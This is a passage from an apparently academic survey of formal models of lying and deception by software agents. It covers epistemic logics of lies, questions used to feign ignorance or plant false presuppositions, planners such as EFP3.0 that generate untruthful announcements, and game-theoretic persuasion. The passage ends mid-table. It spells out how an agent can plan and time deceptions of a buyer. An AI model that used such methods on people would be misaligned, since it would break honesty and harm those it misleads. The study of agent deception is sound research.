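Following one agent's arrows and then the other's gives a nested belief. From the real world, the buyer's arrows lead to both worlds, so the buyer has no view on whether the car is safe. The dealer believes the car is unsafe in the unsafe world and safe in the safe world. The buyer therefore believes that the dealer has a view, but doesn't know what it is.

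### Removing worlds and removing arrows

In Jan Plaza's public announcement logic, a truthful announcement removes every world in which the statement is false. If car1 were safe and someone announced this, only the safe world would remain. Both agents would believe that the car is safe, that the other believes it, and so on without limit. The logic does not allow lies, because announcing that an unsafe car is safe would remove the real world.

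Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016), in *True Lies*, use an alternative that Jelle Gerbrandy and Willem Groeneveld introduced in 1997. It keeps all the worlds and removes only the arrows that lead to worlds where the statement is false. Write [φ]ψ for "after the announcement of φ, ψ is true". The logic then has this law:

[φ]B_j(ψ) ↔ B_j(φ → [φ]ψ)

The hearer will believe ψ after φ is announced if it already believes that announcing φ when φ is true would make ψ true. This condition depends only on what the hearer believes, so a lie changes the hearer's beliefs in the same way as a true statement.

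Suppose a website that both agents read falsely claims that car1 is safe. The buyer loses its arrows to the unsafe world, which is the real one, and now considers only the safe world possible. The dealer's only arrow from the real world led back to that world, so the announcement removes it too. The dealer then considers no world possible, and it believes every statement because every statement is trivially true in all of zero worlds. This is an odd result for a dealer that has inspected the car, and it would be even odder if the dealer had told the lie.

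Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, which he later published as "Dynamics of Lying", therefore distinguishes between an outside observer who lies to the agents and an agent who lies to another agent. The outsider has no beliefs in the model, so its lie is simply a false statement. When the dealer is the liar, the model treats "car1 is safe" as the announcement that the dealer believes it, B_i(p), and only the buyer's arrows change. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) describes logics of lying as relaxing FIPA's requirement that speakers believe what they assert. After the dealer's lie, the model looks like this:

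| World | The dealer considers possible | The buyer considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe (real) | Unsafe | Safe |
| Safe | Safe | Safe |

The dealer still believes that the car is unsafe, and it also believes that the buyer thinks it is safe. The buyer believes that the car is safe, that the dealer agrees, and that the dealer knows they agree. The AgentSpeak rules of Panisson and colleagues add nested beliefs like these one entry at a time, but in this model they all follow from removing the buyer's two arrows to the unsafe world. The model leaves out the dealer's intention to be believed because its arrows represent only beliefs.

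### Credulous, sceptical and revising hearers

Van Ditmarsch describes three kinds of hearer. A credulous hearer believes everything it is told, even if that makes its beliefs inconsistent. A sceptical hearer believes only what is consistent with its current beliefs. A revising hearer also believes everything it is told, but changes its other beliefs to keep them consistent. These labels are unrelated to the trust thresholds of Sarkadi and colleagues' buyers.

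If the buyer has no view on car1, all three kinds of buyer believe the dealer's lie. They respond differently if a mechanic has already told the buyer that the car is unsafe. The credulous buyer then has arrows only to unsafe worlds, and the lie removes them all. With no arrows left, it believes every statement, including both that the car is safe and that it is unsafe. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch (2026), in *The Dynamic Turn in Paraconsistency*, call such an agent "crazy". Further announcements can't make its beliefs consistent again, because they can only remove arrows. A Jason agent that stores both safe(car1) and ¬safe(car1) avoids this problem, since its interpreter doesn't infer every other statement from the contradiction.

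The sceptical buyer has no arrow to a world where the car is safe, so it ignores the lie.

To represent the buyer who revises beliefs, the model has to rank the worlds by plausibility, and the buyer believes what is true in the most plausible ones. The mechanic's report made the safe world less plausible without ruling it out, and the dealer's lie reverses the ranking. *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) applies both methods to an agent, Alice, who changes her mind. The standard update leaves her believing both p and ¬p, while a "soft" update, which only reorders the worlds, leaves her believing just p.

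The order of the messages matters too, as the last column shows:

| Buyer | No view, then hears the lie | Believes the car is unsafe, then hears the lie | Hears the lie, then the mechanic's true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | Believes it is safe | Believes everything | Believes everything |
| Sceptical | Believes it is safe | Believes it is unsafe | Believes it is safe |
| Revising | Believes it is safe | Believes it is safe | Believes it is unsafe |

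The sceptical buyer believes whoever speaks first, so a dealer should try to reach this buyer before the mechanic does. This kind of scepticism protects false beliefs just as well as true ones. With the revising buyer, who believes whoever speaks last, the dealer should try to speak after the mechanic.

### Contradictions and unreliable speakers

None of the three buyers considers whether the speaker might be lying, though people often do. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch took their inspiration from Coup, a card game in which players may lie about their cards and others may challenge them to show one. A player who hears Cath claim a card and then deny having it concludes that Cath is lying, rather than believing both statements, and may challenge her.

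Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch use a paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Their model has a world where Cath holds the card, one where she doesn't, and a third where "Cath holds the card" is both true and false. Cath's claim to hold the card removes a listener's arrows to the world where the statement is only false, and her denial removes the arrows to the world where it is only true. Neither removes the arrows to the third world, so the listener has contradictory beliefs about the card but sensible ones about everything else. When Cath shows the card, the listener can recover through a soft update. Ongaratto and van Ditmarsch concede that one version of their model can't distinguish a lie from an error or a malfunction.

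Other logics rate the source. In *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), an intelligence officer grades a source's reliability from A to F, and the grade determines how much the message changes the officer's ranking of possible worlds. *Dynamic Logic of Trust-Based Beliefs* (2025) combines beliefs based on trust with public announcements, and gives a complete set of axioms and an algorithm for checking whether a formula holds in a given model.

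*Communication Modalities* (2024) deals with computer networks in which faulty machines can send anything, including lies. A machine may not even be sure that it is working correctly itself, so its belief in p is defined as knowledge of a conditional:

B_i(p) = K_i(correct_i → p)

The machine knows only that if it is working correctly, p is true. Likewise, a message from another machine justifies only the conclusion that if the sender is working correctly, it believes p. A cautious buyer who hears "car1 is safe" could similarly conclude only that if the dealer is honest, the dealer believes the car is safe. That conclusion is sound but of little use until the buyer has evidence about the dealer's honesty.

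### Statements that become false or true when someone makes them

Saying that car1 is safe doesn't make it any safer. But a statement about what the hearer believes can become false, or true, because the hearer has heard it. The standard example is the Moore sentence, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. Suppose a mechanic truthfully tells a buyer with no view on the car:

"Car1 is unsafe, and you don't believe that it is."

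¬p ∧ ¬B_j(¬p)

The sentence is true in the unsafe world and false in the safe one, so the buyer rules out the safe world and comes to believe that the car is unsafe. This makes the second half of the sentence false, which makes the whole sentence false. The mechanic was honest and the buyer has learned something true, but the mechanic could not truthfully repeat the sentence.

Now suppose the car is still unsafe, the buyer again has no view, and the dealer says:

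"Either car1 is safe or you believe that it is."

p ∨ B_j(p)

Suppose a seller tells a buyer, "The car is safe, or you believe it is safe," when the car is unsafe and the buyer has no view. Both halves are false, so this is a lie. If p means that the car is safe, the sentence is p ∨ B_j(p). It is true in the safe world and false in the unsafe one, where the buyer has no view. The buyer therefore rules out the unsafe world and comes to believe that the car is safe, which makes the second half, and so the whole sentence, true. Ågotnes and colleagues call this a true lie, and prove that p ∨ B_j(p) always becomes true if it was false before the announcement.

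They classify statements by what happens to their truth:

| | True after the announcement | False after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| **True before it** | Successful: "Car1 is unsafe" | Self-refuting: "Car1 is unsafe, and you don't believe that it is" |
| **False before it** | True lie: "Either car1 is safe or you believe that it is" | Impossible lie: "Car1 is safe" |

An impossible lie is one that cannot become true by being told, so every ordinary lie about a car is impossible in this sense. The name is confusing because a dealer can tell such a lie and a buyer can believe it.

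"You believe that car1 is safe" is technically a true lie as well, but only because it makes the buyer's beliefs inconsistent. A buyer that doesn't believe car1 is safe is aware that it doesn't, so the statement is false in every world it considers possible. A credulous buyer accepts the statement anyway, loses all its arrows, and then believes everything, including that car1 is safe. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore single out believable true lies, which the hearer considers possible beforehand and can accept without becoming inconsistent.

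An auditor who judges agents by whether their messages are true can miss a believable true lie. If the auditor checked the dealer's statement just after the buyer heard it, the statement would be true, but the buyer would have been deceived into believing that an unsafe car is safe.

Lies can also come true because the hearers act on them. In another example from *True Lies*, two friends hesitate to go to a party. Each is privately told, falsely, that the other is going, so both change their minds and go. *True Lies* also discusses the legend of Pang Juan, an ancient Chinese general who lit a torch to read a carving that said he would die under that tree. The torch gave away his position to soldiers waiting in ambush. Ågotnes and colleagues conclude that the carving is not a true lie in their logic, because he would have died whatever it said.

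Repeating a statement about beliefs can change its truth again. *True Lies* proves that for any pattern of true and false, there is a model in which a repeated statement follows that pattern. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) shows that, for a single agent with knowledge, the statements the agent could never know are those that become false after being truthfully announced enough times.

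### An onlooker who knows about the lie

A lie can leave an onlooker with quite different beliefs from those of its target. *Changing agents and ascribing beliefs in dynamic epistemic logic* (Singh, Lodaya and Khemani, 2022) shows this with *The Gruffalo*, a children's book by Julia Donaldson. A mouse scares off a fox by inventing a monster, the gruffalo, that likes to eat foxes.

They describe the lie as several events, one for each way an agent might see it. In one event the mouse makes something up, in another a gruffalo really exists, and in a third nothing happens. Arrows show which events each agent considers possible, as they already do for worlds. The new model pairs each old world with each event that could have occurred in it, and an agent considers a pair possible if it considered both the world and the event possible. The gruffalo enters the model as an additional agent that exists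 only in the worlds the fox considers possible.

An owl may be elsewhere during the conversation, or it may be eavesdropping without the others noticing:

| Agent | Is there a gruffalo? | Does the fox believe in it? | Does the owl know about the lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | No | Yes | No |
| Fox | Yes | Yes | No: the fox doesn't think there was a lie |
| Owl that is elsewhere | No | No | No: the owl doesn't think there was a lie |
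| Owl that is eavesdropping | No | Yes | Yes |

Both owls are right that there is no gruffalo, so a model that recorded only beliefs about plain facts would treat them alike. But only the eavesdropping owl knows that the mouse has deceived the fox, and it could warn the fox. Although nobody has lied to the mouse, it falsely believes that this owl noticed nothing, so it has no reason to guard against a warning.

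In the story, the mouse later tells the owl about an owl-eating gruffalo while the fox is away. The fox and the owl then both believe in the gruffalo, and each believes that the other does not.

Then a real gruffalo appears. The mouse tells it that the other animals are terrified of mice, and takes it to meet the fox. The fox sees the gruffalo and runs away, but the gruffalo concludes that the fox is afraid of the mouse. Its only mistake is about why the fox ran. To represent this scene, Singh and colleagues have to add plain facts such as "the fox feels threatened", and they do not try to model the running away.

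### Detecting lies in a protocol

An agent that knows the rules of an interaction can sometimes detect a lie because later events do not fit it. *Telling Lies in Process Algebra*, by Mousavi and Varshosaz, studies this in protocols, which specify who may send what and when. In their model, each action has real content and an appearance to each participant. A lie makes one action look like another, and a concealed action looks as if nothing happened.

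One of their examples is a game called Liar's Coin. Player 1 bets on heads and player 2 on tails, each staking 10 kronor. Player 1 tosses the coin in secret and announces a result. If she announces tails, she loses her stake. If she announces heads, player 2 can pass and lose his stake, or add another 10 kronor and challenge her to reveal the coin. In this version, player 1 never lies when the coin lands heads, since she would gain nothing by it.

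Player 2 knows these rules but is credulous. When he hears "heads", he considers only the runs of the game in which the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, he now has a false belief. He never finds out if he passes, but if he challenges, he receives 20 kronor, which cannot happen in any run where the coin landed heads. He then has no possible run left, just as the credulous buyer had no possible world left. Mousavi and Varshosaz count this as detecting the lie. The same inconsistency made the buyer's beliefs useless, but player 2 can infer from it that someone has sent an untruthful message.

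They also give two conditions under which every participant's beliefs remain consistent in every run. The first is that, for each run, the protocol allows a counterpart that the participant can accept as what really happened. The second is stricter and applies to individual messages. If a participant sometimes sees action a as b, it must always see a real b as b, and an action that carries no information must look as if nothing happened. They suggest software could check the second condition automatically.

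These conditions are meant to show that a protocol's model of belief makes sense, but they also mean that participants never detect a lie the way player 2 does. A designer who wants to expose liars needs a protocol that can break the first condition. Liar's Coin breaks it because a challenge forces player 1 to reveal the coin. The model doesn't explain why player 2 would challenge, since he believes the coin landed heads and should expect to lose.

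### What nested beliefs cost

Models with nested beliefs can grow quickly. In Singh and colleagues' method, the number of new worlds can be as high as the number of old worlds times the number of events. Their version of *The Gruffalo* has six worlds after the mouse lies to the fox and the owl, and eight by the time the gruffalo has met the fox. If every message involved three events (what really happened, what the target thinks happened, and nothing at all), ten messages could turn one world into 3¹⁰ = 59,049. Checking a belief in a finished model is quick, so the main difficulty is the model's size.

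Finding out whether a suitable announcement exists is harder still. Arbitrary public announcement logic has an operator, written ⟨•⟩, for "there is a true announcement after which". For two buyers j and k, the formula

⟨•⟩(K_j(p) ∧ ¬K_k(p))

means that some true announcement would let j know that the car is safe while k would not know it. Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and French (2024), in *The Undecidability of Quantified Announcements*, prove that with two or more agents, no program can take any formula of this logic and always determine whether it could be true in some model. Their proof turns a tiling problem, whether copies of given tiles can cover an infinite grid, into a question about announcements. No program can solve that problem in general. Earlier proofs needed five agents. The same result holds if the announcement may contain only what members of a particular group know, and also if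 the remaining agents may speak at the same time.

These results are about truthful announcements, but *The Undecidability of Arbitrary Arrow Update Logic* (2016) gives a similar result for a logic of updates that remove arrows, as believed lies do.

If a dealer has a finite model of two particular buyers, a program can always determine whether some truthful announcement would have the effect the dealer wants in that model, though it may take a long time. The undecidability is a bigger problem for someone who wants to prove that agents are safe from manipulation whatever they believe at the start, because no general procedure can settle every such question, even if the manipulator never lies.

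The difficulty comes from allowing announcements about beliefs, not just from hearers having nested beliefs. *Quantifying over Boolean announcements* (2017) keeps the nested beliefs but allows announcements only about plain facts, which makes the problem decidable. *Positive Announcements* (2018) allows statements about what agents know but not about what they don't know, which excludes Moore sentences. Checking whether a formula of that logic is true in a given model is PSPACE-complete.

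Even if the dealer knows that a suitable announcement exists, it may not know which one to make. Suppose one kind of buyer thinks heavy cars are safe and distrusts new models, while another thinks new models are safe and distrusts heavy cars. Car1 is both heavy and a new model. Mentioning its weight will convince the first kind of buyer that it is safe, and mentioning that it is new will convince the second, but a dealer that can't tell the two kinds apart doesn't know which fact to mention.

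## Using questions to prepare and carry out a deception

A dealer that can't tell whether a buyer trusts heavy cars or new models can ask before it mentions either feature of car1. The dealer can also use a question to give the buyer a false impression of what the dealer knows or cares about, or to introduce a false claim about the car.

### Three uses of a question

Suppose the dealer asks, "Do you feel safer in a heavy car or in a new model?" and the buyer answers that it has always trusted heavy cars. The dealer can now tell a half-truth by mentioning the car's weight and leaving out that the model is new. A question can also reveal desires. If the buyer says it hopes to drive home in a car today, the dealer learns that the buyer probably won't wait for a mechanic.

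The dealer can also ask a question to seem ignorant. It believes that the brakes are worn (q), but after a test drive it asks, "Would you say the brakes are worn?" The buyer replies that they felt fine. A buyer that thinks the dealer doesn't know about the brakes has no reason to suspect it of hiding anything. Similarly, the dealer can feign interest in the buyer's family by asking about them, which may lead the buyer to like and trust it more.

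Finally, the dealer can use a presupposition, which is something a speaker takes for granted or pretends to, to deceive the buyer. It asks, "Did you know that car1 has new brakes?" when the dealer knows it doesn't. A buyer with no information to the contrary will probably accept that car1 has new brakes to make sense of the question, and may answer, "No, I didn't."

With p for "car1 is safe", h for "car1 is heavy" and Bif for a firm belief either way, the exchanges change the two agents as follows:

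| The dealer's purpose | Changes in the buyer | Changes in the dealer |
|---|---|---|
| To learn what the buyer trusts | Believes, correctly, that the dealer wants to know this | Believes B_j(h → p); now desires B_j(h) |
| To seem ignorant | Falsely believes ¬Bif_i(q) and D_i(Bif_i(q)) | Believes that the buyer hasn't noticed the wear; no new desire |
| To plant a presupposition | Falsely believes b and B_i(b); may now desire to buy | Believes B_j(b); no new desire |

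AgentSpeak's ask-if message can't carry a presupposition, so a buyer would come to believe b only if its programmer had written a plan for that. An agent that converses in ordinary English receives a question and its presupposition together.

### Whether a question can be a lie

In *Can a Question Be a Lie?*, Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of insincere question. In the first, the asker pretends to have an attitude, such as wanting to know whether someone's family is well. In the second, the asker wants the hearer to accept a false presupposition about something other than the asker's attitudes. In their example, Harry asks Rosa, "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" when he knows that John doesn't.

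The philosopher Andreas Stokke argues that neither kind can be a lie. By his definition, a liar has to *say* something it believes is false and propose to make it common ground, which is what both sides take for granted. Harry has presupposed that John owns a Mercedes but hasn't said so, so he is misleading but not lying. Stuart Green reaches the same conclusion because questions are neither true nor false. He is right about the question itself, but its presupposition is either true or false.

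Viebahn and colleagues tested whether ordinary English speakers agree with Stokke. In one story, Anna wants Billy to think there is a maths exam tomorrow, so she texts him, "Have you revised for the maths exam tomorrow?" There is no exam, but Billy believes there is. Participants read eight such stories. Among the 242 who answered yes or no, between 72% and 97% said the asker had lied, depending on the story and on whether they could also call the asker misleading or deceptive. About 94% said the same of an ordinary false statement.

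Viebahn and colleagues tested whether people call any deception a lie by giving new participants some of these questions along with two other kinds of deception, all intended and successful. When asked only about lying, an average of 93% of participants called the questions lies, compared with 50% for true statements with false implications and 44% for deceptive behaviour, such as packing bags and leaving in a taxi to fool a neighbour. A further experiment compared questions with statements of the same false claims. On a scale from 1 to 7, the statements scored between 6.8 and 6.9 as lies and the questions between 5.8 and 6.6. People evidently think of these questions as lies, though slightly less typical ones.

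They judge requests the same way. More than 94% said that a childless man lied when he asked a stranger, "Could you spare one pound for my ill son?" His question is also a lie under the formula from Sakama and colleagues if presupposing something counts as communicating it.

These experiments tested only false presuppositions about matters other than the asker's own attitudes, so they don't settle the case of the dealer that feigns ignorance about the brakes. *Is this a bullshit question?* (Robinson, Alfano and Astola, 2025) points out that an insincere question still expresses a desire to know, just as an insincere assertion expresses a belief. The dealer has expressed a desire it doesn't have, but it hasn't stated or presupposed anything false about the brakes, so "insincere" is the safer word for its question.

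Robinson and colleagues focus mainly on bullshit questions, whose askers don't care what the true answer is. Such an asker usually has another purpose, such as introducing a presupposition or flirting. "Did you know that car1 has new brakes?" fits this description because either answer suits the dealer. It differs from a bullshit statement, whose speaker has no belief about the content, because the dealer knows that the brakes are old. Robinson and colleagues suspect that many people would call a question like this both a lie and bullshit, but say that nobody has tested this.

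They suggest that the best sign of a genuine question is that the asker is willing to be surprised by the answer. The dealer's question about heavy cars and new models easily passes this test, because the answer will determine what the dealer says next. A rule against insincere questions would therefore still let the dealer gather the information it needs to tell a half-truth.

### What FIPA requires of an asker

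In FIPA's language, a query is shorthand for a request that the other agent inform the asker. The performative query-ref, for asking "what" or "which", has this precondition:

¬Bref_i(x) ∧ ¬Uref_i(x) ∧ ¬B_i(I_j(Done(inform-ref)))

Here x is the thing the asker wants to identify. The asker must have neither a firm belief (Bref) nor an uncertain one (Uref) about what x is. It must also not believe that the hearer already intends to tell it what x is.

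FIPA's precondition that the sender of a query must not already know the answer rules out feigned ignorance, but it also rules out a teacher quizzing a student. It still allows feigned interest, so a dealer that doesn't know how the buyer's family is may ask even if it doesn't care. The dealer can even intend the effect that FIPA assigns to a query, which is only that the hearer gives the answer. The 1994 KQML semantics was stricter, because it required the sender of an ask-if to want to know the answer.

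The precondition also allows some questions with false presuppositions. Suppose the dealer asks, "What would car1's new brakes be worth to you?" The dealer doesn't know the answer and wants to, so it meets all three conditions, none of which requires it to believe that the new brakes exist. A dealer that obeys FIPA can't tell the buyer that car1 has new brakes, but it can ask a question that presupposes them. To close this gap, the standard would need a condition on what the asker presupposes.

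FIPA's rules also help a dealer that asks questions to get information. A buyer that follows the rules has to answer honestly or refuse, so the dealer can rely on any answer it gets.

### Planning what to ask and what to say next

To combine questions with statements, a dealer has to plan ahead. A planner is a program that receives a starting situation, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a way to reach the goal. In epistemic planning, goals can concern what agents believe or know. According to *Comprehensive Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning* (2021), an agent's goal may be to manipulate what others know about the world or about each other's knowledge. The dealer's goal might be B_j(p), and its plan might look like this:

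1. Ask whether the buyer trusts heavy cars or new models.
2. If the buyer says heavy cars, mention that car1 is heavy. If it says new models, mention that car1 is new.
3. If the buyer refuses to answer or becomes suspicious, stop and make another plan.

The dealer learns which fact to mention by asking, so it can't know in advance which one that will be. It can prepare for every answer before it starts, which is called contingent planning, or it can assume the most likely answer and plan again if it hears a different one. Replanning is less work, but a dealer that hasn't considered how its question might go wrong may make the buyer suspicious.

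*An Agent Framework for Manipulation Games* (Torres, 2021) proposes agents for games in which characters have hidden goals and influence each other through what they say. Whenever something changes, each agent draws conclusions from the new information, reconsiders what the others are trying to achieve, and revises its plans. An agent can make statements, ask questions or request actions. It can also request that another agent ask a question, so a dealer could hide its interest by having someone else question the buyer.

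Torres's example of a precondition for asking about p, that the asker believes neither p nor ¬p, is close to FIPA's. He later argues that an agent can ask without being ignorant, since agents ask to reduce their uncertainty or to make someone think they don't know the answer. If the precondition were binding, an agent that knew the answer couldn't ask in order to seem ignorant. The precondition makes more sense as a convention that hearers rely on and askers can break, and Torres does say that nothing prevents an agent from saying whatever it wants.

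The effects of a message are harder to specify, because they depend on what the hearer thinks the speaker is trying to achieve. The buyer will look for a goal that explains the dealer's question, a process called goal recognition. The dealer therefore has to simulate this reasoning, using what it thinks the buyer believes about the dealer. Torres notes that if those nested beliefs are wrong, the predicted effects may be wrong too, and that the agent has to recompute the effects at every step of planning.

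His example involves three officers in a fantasy army, Aisha, Bo Yang and their superior, Chinira. Aisha has hidden a magical object in the common room of Bo Yang's squad and needs the room empty to fetch it. She tells Chinira that the approaching enemy has a spirit on its side, but leaves out that the report comes from Deepak, who is unreliable. Chinira decides to go and find a book that will defeat the spirit, and asks Bo Yang, through Aisha, to stay behind. Aisha delivers the request, but this time she mentions Deepak. Bo Yang doubts there is a spirit and assumes Chinira wants all the glory. He marches out to fight, and his soldiers leave the room empty for days.

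Aisha asks Bo Yang to do the opposite of what she wants. Her request works only because of what he believes about Chinira, who sincerely wants him to stay. The example contains no questions, but Aisha could have asked one to find out what Bo Yang thought of Chinira.

No program produced this plan. Torres says that parts of the framework, including the planning of actions, have not been implemented, and he leaves prototypes for later work. He identifies existing software that might supply the missing parts, such as Marques and Rovatsos's version of the Contingent-FF planner, which adds requests and yes/no questions.

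### Planners that can lie

*Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* (Fabiano, Burigana and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner that handles lies and gives each hearer an attitude towards each speaker. A trustful hearer believes an announcement, a mistrustful one believes its opposite, and a stubborn one keeps its beliefs. Other agents notice that a speaker is announcing something about a proposition p but don't hear what. Of these, impassive agents keep their beliefs and doubtful ones give up any view on p.

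In one example, an agent announces that a coin is tails up. The trustful hearer believes this, and the mistrustful hearer believes the coin is heads up. Each also thinks the announcer shares its belief, so the mistrustful hearer thinks the announcer lied. The impassive and doubtful agents still don't know which side is up, but they believe the other three agents do.

Each attitude applies only under a stated condition, so an agent could use a question to prepare a deception by influencing whether that condition holds. For example, a modeller could specify that the buyer trusts the dealer unless the buyer believes the dealer knows about the brakes. A question that feigned ignorance would then help the dealer keep the buyer's trust until it lied. Fabiano and colleagues implemented their method in a planner called EFP and tested it, but the rules they describe cover observations and announcements,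 not questions.

Pham, Son and Pontelli (2023), in *Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements*, developed EFP3.0, whose plans can include both lies and bullshit, which they call misleading announcements. In their main example, agent A has the key to a box with a coin inside. A wants to find out which side is up and make B and C believe the opposite. If the coin shows tails, the plan is:

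1. Signal to B to look at the box.
2. Signal to C to look at the box.
3. Open the box.
4. Look inside.
5. Announce that the coin shows heads.

The signals matter because only agents who are looking at the box will believe the announcement. Even those agents believe it only if they have no opinion about the coin and can't tell that A is being untruthful.

Pham and colleagues believe that EFP3.0 is the first epistemic planner to generate untruthful announcements, although Fabiano and colleagues had reported their own implementation two years earlier. In a version of the coin problem that required a lie, EFP3.0's exhaustive search took 36 seconds to find a six-step plan, while its guided search, which counts how many parts of the goal have been achieved, took 1.3 seconds. But in another problem, about boxes in a corridor, the guided search found nothing in an hour, while the exhaustive search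 found a four-step plan in 1.5 seconds.

EFP3.0 can't produce the dealer's plan, because it has no action for asking a question and its plans are fixed sequences. These limits don't matter in the coin example, because the problem description already states that the coin shows tails, so the planner can include "announce heads" before A has looked. A modeller could record the buyer's preference as a plain fact and treat the question as an observation of it, but the plan still couldn't make what the dealer says next depend on the answer.

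### When it pays to ask first

This calculation is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the two kinds of buyer are equally common. The dealer convinces a buyer that car1 is safe if it mentions only the feature that the buyer trusts, and otherwise fails. If it guesses which feature that is, it succeeds half the time.

If it asks, the answer correctly identifies what the buyer trusts with probability 0.9, and the question raises no suspicion with probability 0.8. A suspicious buyer believes nothing the dealer then says. Assume that these two probabilities are independent, so suspicious buyers are as likely as others to give a correct answer. Asking first then succeeds with probability

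0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72

More generally, let A be the probability that the answer is correct, whichever kind of buyer gives it. Let U be the probability that the buyer stays unsuspicious, and P₀ the chance of success with the best guess. If A is greater than P₀, the dealer should act on whatever answer it gets, and it succeeds with probability A × U. If A is no greater than P₀, no answer is strong enough to change the dealer's choice, so the question can only raise suspicion. Asking therefore improves the dealer's chances exactly when

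A × U > P₀

With answers that are 90% reliable, the dealer in the example should ask as long as fewer than about 44% of buyers become suspicious. But if 80% of buyers trust heavy cars, it should just mention the weight, which would succeed 80% of the time, compared with 72% for asking. Asking is more useful when there are more kinds of buyer. With four equally common kinds, each moved by a different fact, a guess would succeed only a quarter of the time.

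The independence assumption may well be wrong, since suspicious buyers have a reason to hide what they think. If suspicious buyers gave all the incorrect answers, the chance of success would rise to 0.8, because the dealer would have failed with those buyers anyway. If unsuspicious buyers gave all of them, it would fall to 0.7, but even then asking would succeed more often than guessing.

Suspicion may also cost the dealer more than one sale, because the buyer could warn others. Let G be the gain from success, L the loss from failure, and K the extra loss from arousing suspicion. Asking then pays on average if

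(A × U − P₀) × (G + L) > (1 − U) × K

In the example, this means that K must be less than 1.1 times G + L.

A dealer that notices the buyer's suspicion can drop the plan. If it attempts the deception with only 80% of buyers and succeeds with 90% of those, its overall success rate is still 72%, but failed attempts fall from 28% of buyers to 8%. The cautious dealer of Sarkadi and colleagues attempts a deception only if it estimates its chance of success at 0.75 or more, so it would not risk a blind guess at 0.5 but would go ahead with an unsuspicious buyer at 0.9. In their terms, asking raises the dealer's confidence in its model of the buyer but risks lowering the buyer's trust.

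An honest dealer with a safe car has the same reason to ask, because it too wants to mention the feature that will convince the buyer. The buyer therefore can't conclude from the question alone that the dealer intends to deceive it.

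## What changes when the hearer expects deception

A buyer that expects deception can consider what the dealer would say if car1 were safe and if it were unsafe. If the dealer would say the same thing in both cases, the buyer learns nothing about the car's safety from the statement. Game theorists have worked out when this happens and how a speaker can still influence a hearer that reasons this way.

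### Cheap talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send and affects payoffs only through the hearer's response. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer, Rayco, thinks that both are equally likely. It wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an undemanding one if it is low:

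| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| Sally's ability is high | Sally 2, Rayco 1 | Sally 0, Rayco 0 |
| Sally's ability is low | Sally 0, Rayco 0 | Sally 1, Rayco 3 |

With these payoffs, Sally tells the truth and Rayco believes her, because the wrong job would be bad for both of them. If the demanding job paid better and poor work were hard to notice, a low-ability Sally would get 2 from it instead of 0. The other payoffs stay the same, but Sally now wants to claim high ability whether or not she has it. Rayco therefore ignores what she says and gives her the undemanding job, which is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one.

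The temptation to lie hurts Rayco, whose average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5, and a high-ability Sally, who gets 0 instead of 2 because Rayco can't rely on her true claim. It doesn't help a low-ability Sally, who gets 1 either way. A dealer that profits from every sale has the same problem, because a buyer that knows about the profit will ignore the statement "Car1 is safe", even if it is true.

Interests often conflict only in part. A dealer that wants customers to return may want to exaggerate a car's condition only slightly. Suppose the condition is a number from 0 to 1, the buyer thinks all values equally likely, and the dealer wants the buyer to believe a number 0.1 higher than the true one. Precise claims won't work, because the dealer would add 0.1 if the buyer believed them, and would add 0.2 if the buyer subtracted 0.1 to correct for the exaggeration.

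Vague claims can still carry information when the buyer expects exaggeration. Suppose the buyer takes "poor" to mean a condition below 0.3 and "good" to mean one above 0.3, and so estimates the condition at 0.15 or 0.65. A dealer whose car is at 0.25 wants the buyer to believe it is at 0.35. "Good" would put the buyer's estimate 0.3 above that target and "poor" only 0.2 below it, so the dealer honestly says "poor". A dealer whose car is at exactly 0.3 is indifferent between the two words. In general, if the dealer wants to exaggerate by b, the dividing line between "poor" and "good" is at 0.5 − 2b. Once b reaches 0.25, there is no dividing line and the dealer's words carry no information.

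An equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for the speaker and one for the hearer, that neither would gain by changing alone. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that under standard assumptions, the speaker in every equilibrium in effect reports only which part of a range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, but the theorem stands. The dealer in such an equilibrium is vague but doesn't deceive the buyer, because the buyer knows how vague the dealer's words are.

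There is also always an equilibrium in which the hearer ignores everything. If Rayco doesn't listen, Sally has no reason to say anything meaningful, and if she says nothing meaningful, Rayco has no reason to listen. Farrell and Rabin consider this equilibrium absurd when the two share a language and have no reason to mislead each other. They think people start from the usual meaning of a statement and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" The buyer in Sarkadi and colleagues' model never asks this question. Farrell and Rabin observe that real people lie less, and question each other less, than game theory suggests they should.

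*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes another family of models, in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A dealer might have an inspection report that it can hide but not forge. A buyer that expects the dealer to hide a bad report should treat a missing report as bad news. The dealer with the best car then shows its report, which makes the remaining silent dealers look worse, so the next best shows its report too, and so on. Silence no longer deceives the buyer if the buyer knows that the dealer has a report and that showing it costs nothing.

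### A prosecutor who cannot lie

A speaker that can't lie may do better than one that can. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without further evidence she acquits everyone.

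The prosecutor chooses an investigation in advance, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and he must report the result honestly. The judge knows which investigation he chose and that he chose it to get convictions. A perfect investigation would convict the 30% who are guilty. His best choice always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

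| | Result points to guilt | Result points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
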